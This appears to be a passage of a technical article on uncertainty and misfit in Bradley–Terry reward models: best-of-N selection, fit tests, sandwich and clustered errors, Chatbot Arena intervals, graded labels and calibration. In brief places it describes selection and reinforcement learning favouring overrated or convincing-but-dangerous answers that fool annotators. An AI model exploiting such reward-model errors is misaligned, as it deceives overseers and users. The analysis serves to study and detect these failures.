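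| N | Highest estimated reward | Highest lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

The lower limit did better at every N, by 0.7–2.2%. Across these and three other selection rules, it did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. But subtracting the uncertainty did not slow the fall in measured quality between N = 40 and N = 128, which was about 50 points with either method. Such a fall is expected when selection increasingly favours overrated answers.

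One possible reason is that u is almost the same for every response, so subtracting it lowers all the scores by about the same amount and rarely changes which one is highest. The intervals for the film reviews and the cocktail recipes, for example, both extend 1.16 points either side of the estimated difference, although the texts have little in common.

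## Whether the Bradley–Terry assumption hides uncertainty

Most of the intervals in the previous section assume the Bradley–Terry formula is correct, so they account for uncertainty about which scores fit the labels but not for the chance that no scores fit. The formula also gives each pair a single probability, although people can produce the same probability for quite different reasons. Both criticisms are right, but the first also applies to nonparametric estimators, and developers can recover part of what the intervals leave out by collecting more informative labels.

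### Three meanings of a 50% share

Suppose annotators choose draft A over draft B exactly half the time. They may all find the drafts equally good, or half may strongly prefer A and the other half B, or A may be clearly better but nobody reads the drafts before clicking. The Bradley–Terry model fits a reward gap of zero in every case. The gap's 95% interval is ±0.39 with 100 independent labels and ±0.04 with 10,000, so the developer can estimate the gap precisely and still not know which explanation is correct.

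The reason affects what the developer should do. If people are indifferent, either draft will do. If they are divided, any fixed choice disappoints half of them, and a model that adapts to the user might be better. If they are careless, the developer needs new labels. A few extra questions would separate the three cases if one explanation held for everyone:

| Reason for the 50% share | Same answer when asked again | Chooses "tie" if offered | Right on a pair with an obvious answer |
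|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Half the time | Nearly always | Nearly always |
| Divided population | Nearly always | Rarely | Nearly always |
| Careless clicking | Half the time | A third of the time | Half the time |

Real annotations are usually a mixture of committed and random answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes an annotator who either is fully committed and answers with the ideal probability, or answers at random. If a quarter of the answers are committed and 90% of those favour A, the overall share for A is 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 50%, or 60%. The share would also be 60% if every annotator were committed and the drafts were nearly equal.

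Divided populations can be hard to identify even with labels on many pairs. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that paired labels alone cannot identify the mix of annotator types, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Suppose half the population ranks three drafts A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50/50, as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. Full rankings would show the difference, because B is always second in the divided population but comes first for a third of the people in the other. A developer could reconstruct those rankings by recording who gave each label and asking each person about all three pairs.

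### Intervals for a table that does not fit

In the earlier table of three drafts, 80 of 100 people prefer A to B, 80 prefer B to C and 70 prefer A to C. The Bradley–Terry fit puts neighbouring drafts 0.756 apart, with a standard error of 0.18. That gives a probability of 0.68 that A beats B, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 0.75, which excludes the observed share of 0.80.

| Method | A over B | A over C |
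|---|---|---|
| Observed share | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Interval from that pair's labels alone | 0.72–0.88 | 0.61–0.79 |
| Bradley–Terry, usual standard error | 0.60–0.75 | 0.76–0.87 |
| Bradley–Terry, sandwich standard error | 0.60–0.75 | 0.75–0.87 |
| Pooled under strong transitivity | 0.72–0.81 | 0.72–0.81 |

The observed share has sampling error too, so it can fall outside the interval even if the model is right. A fit test accounts for this. For each pair, we square the difference between observed and fitted wins and divide by the model's predicted variance, np(1 − p), where n is the number of labels and p is the fitted win probability. The three pairs contribute 6.6, 6.6 and 9.6, which total 22.8.

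To judge whether 22.8 is large, we need the degrees of freedom. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) gives these as m − (n − 1) for m compared pairs and n items, which here is 3 − 2 = 1. If the Bradley–Terry model were correct and the labels independent, a total this large would occur about twice in a million samples. Singh and Davidov developed their theory for numerical outcomes, such as points margins, and consider their extension to yes/no labels not fully satisfactory. But with 100 labels per pair, the standard chi-squared approximation used here is accurate enough.

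A larger sample would make the interval more misleading. If 10,000 people had compared each pair and the shares had stayed the same, the Bradley–Terry interval for A over B would run from 0.67 to 0.69.

The pooled estimate has a milder version of the same problem. It treats the labels as 300 trials with one common probability, which gives every pair an interval from 0.72 to 0.81 and excludes the observed 0.70 for A over C. The evidence against this model is much weaker, since sampling error would violate the expected order by this much about 5% of the time if the three true shares were equal. But the interval leaves out even that doubt because, like the narrow Turnbull intervals for price data, it accounts only for sampling error and assumes that the pooling is right.

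The intervals computed from each pair's own labels avoid both assumptions, but they can't be used to predict how a fourth draft would do against the other three.

### Robust standard errors and clustered votes

The usual standard error assumes that labels vary around the fitted probabilities as much as the model predicts. The sandwich covariance uses their actual variation instead. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) gives a version for Bradley–Terry scores. Without its optional weights and penalty, it is

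Cov(θ̂) ≈ J⁻¹ S J⁻¹

J = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)vᵢvᵢᵀ

S = Σ (pᵢ − zᵢ)²vᵢvᵢᵀ

The vector vᵢ has a 1 for the first item in comparison i, a −1 for the second and zeros elsewhere, and zᵢ is 1 if the first item won. J is the Fisher information. If the model is correct, (pᵢ − zᵢ)² is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on average, so S is close to J and the formula's result is close to the usual J⁻¹.

For the three drafts, the sandwich formula lowers the standard error of the gap between A and B from 0.181 to 0.174 and raises the standard error of the gap between A and C from 0.197 to 0.217. Neither change brings the observed share inside the interval. In large samples, the formula correctly estimates how much the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores would vary from sample to sample, even when the model is wrong, but it does not measure how far those scores are from the true preferences.

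The formula can also allow for annotators who supply several labels. The investigator adds up the terms (pᵢ − zᵢ)vᵢ for each annotator and multiplies each total by its own transpose, instead of squaring each label's error separately. If an annotator consistently favours the same side, their errors add up instead of cancelling, and S becomes larger.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for the size of this effect. Clustering multiplies the variance by about

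1 + ρ(B − 1)

where B is the number of labels per person and ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between people. Suppose ten people give ten labels each on one pair, A wins 80 times, and ρ is 0.1. The variance is 1.9 times as large as for independent labels, so the standard error of the gap rises from 0.25 to 0.34.

Clustering can also make a correct model appear to fail the fit test. If the labels on the three drafts had come from ten people per pair in the same way, we could roughly correct the total of 22.8 by dividing it by 1.9, which gives 12. That would still be strong evidence against the model. If each person had repeated one answer ten times, the divisor would be 10 and the result 2.3, which is unremarkable.

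However, ten annotators are too few for a reliable clustered standard error, because the formula estimates the variation between people from only ten totals. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that clustered intervals based on large-sample theory can fail in small samples.

Leaderboards that rank language models by human votes have many more voters. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) compared sandwich intervals with a bootstrap, which refits the scores to many random resamples of the data. They chose the sandwich intervals because these were narrower in large samples, so robust intervals aren't necessarily wider. They also simulated votes from a Bradley–Terry model, because the true scores behind real votes are unknown, and found that the intervals contained the true scores about as often as intended. This shows that the intervals work when the model is correct.

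About 90,000 people had cast the site's 240,000 votes, an average of 2.7 each. With ρ = 0.1, the rule of thumb implies intervals about 8% wider than for independent votes. But using this average can understate the widening if a few people vote very often. Suppose half the votes come from people who vote once and half from people who vote 50 times. The average person casts about two votes, but averaging over votes instead of people gives B = 25.5, which would make the intervals 86% wider. The real effect is probably smaller, because one person's votes cover many different pairs of models and are less correlated than repeated votes on a single pair.

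Measurements of this effect on real leaderboards are hard to find. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) proposes intervals clustered by judge for a leaderboard of AI agents that operate computers, but all the numbers in the paper are illustrative. Arena, which now publishes the Chatbot Arena rankings, uses confidence intervals to calculate the best and worst rank each model could have, so if the intervals are too narrow, the range of ranks will usually be too narrow as well.

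### Why the fit test needs repeated comparisons

In a typical preference dataset, each prompt has two responses and one comparison between them. The Bradley–Terry model fits that comparison with one reward gap, which leaves 1 − 1 = 0 degrees of freedom per prompt for testing the model. If 70% of people prefer one response, a reward gap of 0.85 fits perfectly, and some gap would fit any other share equally well. Collecting more labels on each pair, even a thousand, therefore could not reveal a misfit within a prompt.

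Singh and Davidov prove that their test has no power when the compared pairs form a tree, with no loops, as when people compare A with B and B with C but never A with C. The two score gaps can then match any two preference shares, and there is no A–C comparison to test whether the gaps add up correctly.

A loop of comparisons is still not enough to detect a misfit if each pair has only one label. In the earlier cycle, each draft beats the next 70% of the time, but the fitted probability is 50% for every pair. With 100 labels per pair, each pair adds (70 − 50)²/25 = 16 to the goodness-of-fit total, which is strong evidence of a misfit. With one label, each pair adds 0.5²/0.25 = 1 whichever draft the annotator chooses, so the total cannot distinguish this cycle from one in which everyone is indifferent.

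Combining many prompts helps detect violations of the Bradley–Terry model only in extreme cases. Suppose each prompt has three responses and each of the three pairs gets one independent label. Under Bradley–Terry, the labels form a cycle on at most 25% of prompts. If the true preferences follow the 70% cycle, the rate is 37%, and about a hundred prompts would usually be enough to detect the violation. But the true shares of 80%, 80% and 70% would produce a cycle on only 22% of prompts, which is within the range Bradley–Terry allows.

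Shared features provide another partial check of the Bradley–Terry assumption. A reward model that uses the same few weights for thousands of prompts can't fit every pair perfectly, so a poor fit may be a sign that the assumption is wrong. But it could also mean that the features are inadequate, even if the logistic curve is right.

According to Singh and Davidov, testing with one comparison per pair requires extra information, such as the amount of noise in the answers or which items are likely to break the pattern. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) looks for a test that needs only a fixed number of comparisons per pair, however many items there are. Such a test suits a tournament in which items are compared with many others, but most responses in reward data are compared with only one.

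The single-score model may well fail a test when the data for one exist. Singh and Davidov analysed nine seasons of NBA basketball, in which 30 teams played each other repeatedly, and rejected the model at the 5% level in every season. The model can still be useful, since Bakshi and colleagues found that correcting a clear violation in Chatbot Arena votes barely changed the ranking.

### Repeated, tied and graded labels

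Two independent annotators who judge the same pair disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Half the disagreement rate therefore estimates the average aleatoric variance, and this estimate does not depend on a link function.

Chiang and colleagues had graduate students, serving as experts, relabel a sample of Chatbot Arena votes. Two experts agreed on 89.8% of comparisons when GPT-4 Turbo faced Llama 2 13B and on 79.4% when it faced GPT-3.5 Turbo, a stronger opponent than Llama. These rates correspond to variances of about 0.05 and 0.10 in a single answer, compared with 0.25 if every answer were a coin toss. Users and experts agreed on 73–83% of comparisons, and Chiang and colleagues attribute the disagreements partly to factual errors that users overlooked.

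Repeated labels can also be used directly in training. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* converts the votes on each pair into a soft label, such as 0.75 when three of four people prefer A. Its experiments, with Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, compare a standard Bradley–Terry model with one trained on the majority's choice. Four votes preserve disagreement that a single label would hide, but they still leave a lot of doubt about any one pair. If the true share preferring A is 75%, the share among four voters has a standard error of 22 percentage points.

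Ties can help to distinguish indifference from division. The Rao–Kupper model adds a parameter λ of at least 1 to Bradley–Terry, so that

P(A wins) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + λe^(r_B))

P(B wins) has the same form with A and B exchanged, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With λ = 2 and equal scores, a win for A, a win for B and a tie each have probability one third. If A and B won equally often with almost no ties, that would suggest a divided population.

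Liu and colleagues, in their 2024 work on graded feedback, consider this model unnecessary for reward modelling, because a reward model needs to capture preferences and does not have to predict ties. They assign numbers to the answers instead, such as 1 for "better", 0.5 for "same" and 0 for "worse". If Z is the number and Δ the score gap, the loss is

−Z log σ(Δ) − (1 − Z) log σ(−Δ)

With yes/no labels, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The method assumes that the average label equals the share of the population that prefers A. To help make this assumption hold, Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response.

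Graded labels are less noisy than yes/no labels when this assumption holds. If 80% of people prefer A, a yes/no label has a variance of 0.16. Three-level labels that are "better" 60% of the time and "same" 40% of the time, with "same" scored as 0.5, have the same average but a variance of 0.06. A hundred of those labels would estimate the share as precisely as about 270 yes/no labels. Liu and colleagues prove that finer grades lower the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a class of models can fit random noise.

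The test used about 80,000 preference pairs. An existing 27-billion-parameter reward model supplied a probability for each pair, and labels at different levels of detail were drawn from that probability. The table shows the average accuracy on RewardBench after five training runs.

| Simulated labels | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 76.7% | 82.4% |
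| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding the middle level. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, accuracy rose by half a percentage point or less.

A further experiment kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the proportion of ties. Going from no ties to 25% hardly changed the Llama model's RewardBench accuracy and raised the Gemma model's from 83.2% to 84.9%. The prediction loss changed much more, falling from 1.04 to 0.33 for Llama and from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma. Without ties, both models ranked over 92% of held-out pairs correctly, but their losses were higher than the 0.69 they would have got by predicting 50% for every pair. The ties probably kept the scores from growing too far apart, as regularization does for unanimous pairs.

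The simulation made the assumption about averages true, so these experiments support graded labels only when that assumption holds. They don't show whether people can judge what 75% of the population would prefer. An annotator who calls a response "slightly better" may be describing their own mild preference.

The loss also discards some of the information in graded labels, because its expected value for a given pair depends only on the average label. The average is 0.5 if everyone answers "same", and also if half the people answer "better" and half "worse", so both cases lead to a reward gap of zero. To tell them apart, the developer has to keep the distribution of the labels as well as their average.

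### What calibration can and cannot catch

A Bradley–Terry model's assumptions are at least explicit. A developer can calculate standard errors from its likelihood, test its fit where there are repeated comparisons, and add terms if the fit is poor. For example, *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses votes between language models on the French site Compar:IA. It adds terms for differences in presentation features between the two responses, then checks how the ranking of the language models changes.

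A flexible score function can also compensate for some errors. In the earlier example, hurried annotators judge the long responses and careful annotators judge the short ones. A neural network can predict the correct probabilities for both groups by learning smaller score gaps between long responses. But reinforcement learning would then give too little weight to differences in quality between long responses.

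Checking calibration on held-out pairs can reveal some of the remaining errors, even with one label per pair. The developer groups pairs with similar predictions and compares the average prediction with the observed share of wins, as *RewardUQ* does for its probability bounds. If a model gives one response in each of 1,000 pairs a 90% chance of winning and that response wins only 850 times, the difference is more than five standard errors. The check would also reveal the misfit for the three drafts, because the model predicts 68% where the observed share is 80%.

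But errors in opposite directions can cancel within a group. Suppose another prompt also has three drafts, and that their observed shares lead to the same fitted scores:

| Pair | Bradley–Terry | First prompt | Second prompt | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| B over C | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| A over C | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

Across the two prompts, the model looks perfectly calibrated, although every prediction is wrong by 12 percentage points. The developer could find the problem by checking each type of prompt separately, but only if the two prompts differ in a way the developer thinks to check.

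Two labels per pair would reveal some of these differences. Suppose a model predicts 70% for every pair, but the true share is 50% for half of the pairs and 90% for the rest. The average is right, so a calibration check with one label per pair would not detect the error. Two annotators would disagree on 42% of pairs if every share were 70%, but on only 34% with the true shares.

An average over all annotators can hide disagreement between groups in the same way. In the college advice example, a prediction that 80% of students prefer essay advice is calibrated for the whole population, but it is too low for students who don't need grants and far too high for those who do. Checking calibration separately for each group would show this, if the developer recorded each annotator's group.

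Rare errors are hard to detect because they barely change the average. Suppose a model predicts, for each of 1,000 pairs, that 99% of careful judges would choose a particular answer. It is right about 995 pairs, but in the other five it favours a dangerous answer that sounds convincing, and only 20% would choose it. The expected share of judges choosing the favoured answer, averaged over all pairs, falls from 99% to 98.6%, which is close to the sampling error. A calibration check would miss these errors entirely if the annotators were fooled too, because it compares the predictions with their labels.

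Held-out pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs, so good calibration on them is weak evidence of good calibration on new kinds of responses. Reinforcement learning moves the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly, including some that were rare among those the annotators judged. To check the reward model's predictions on those responses, the developer has to collect new labels after training, ideally more than one per pair.
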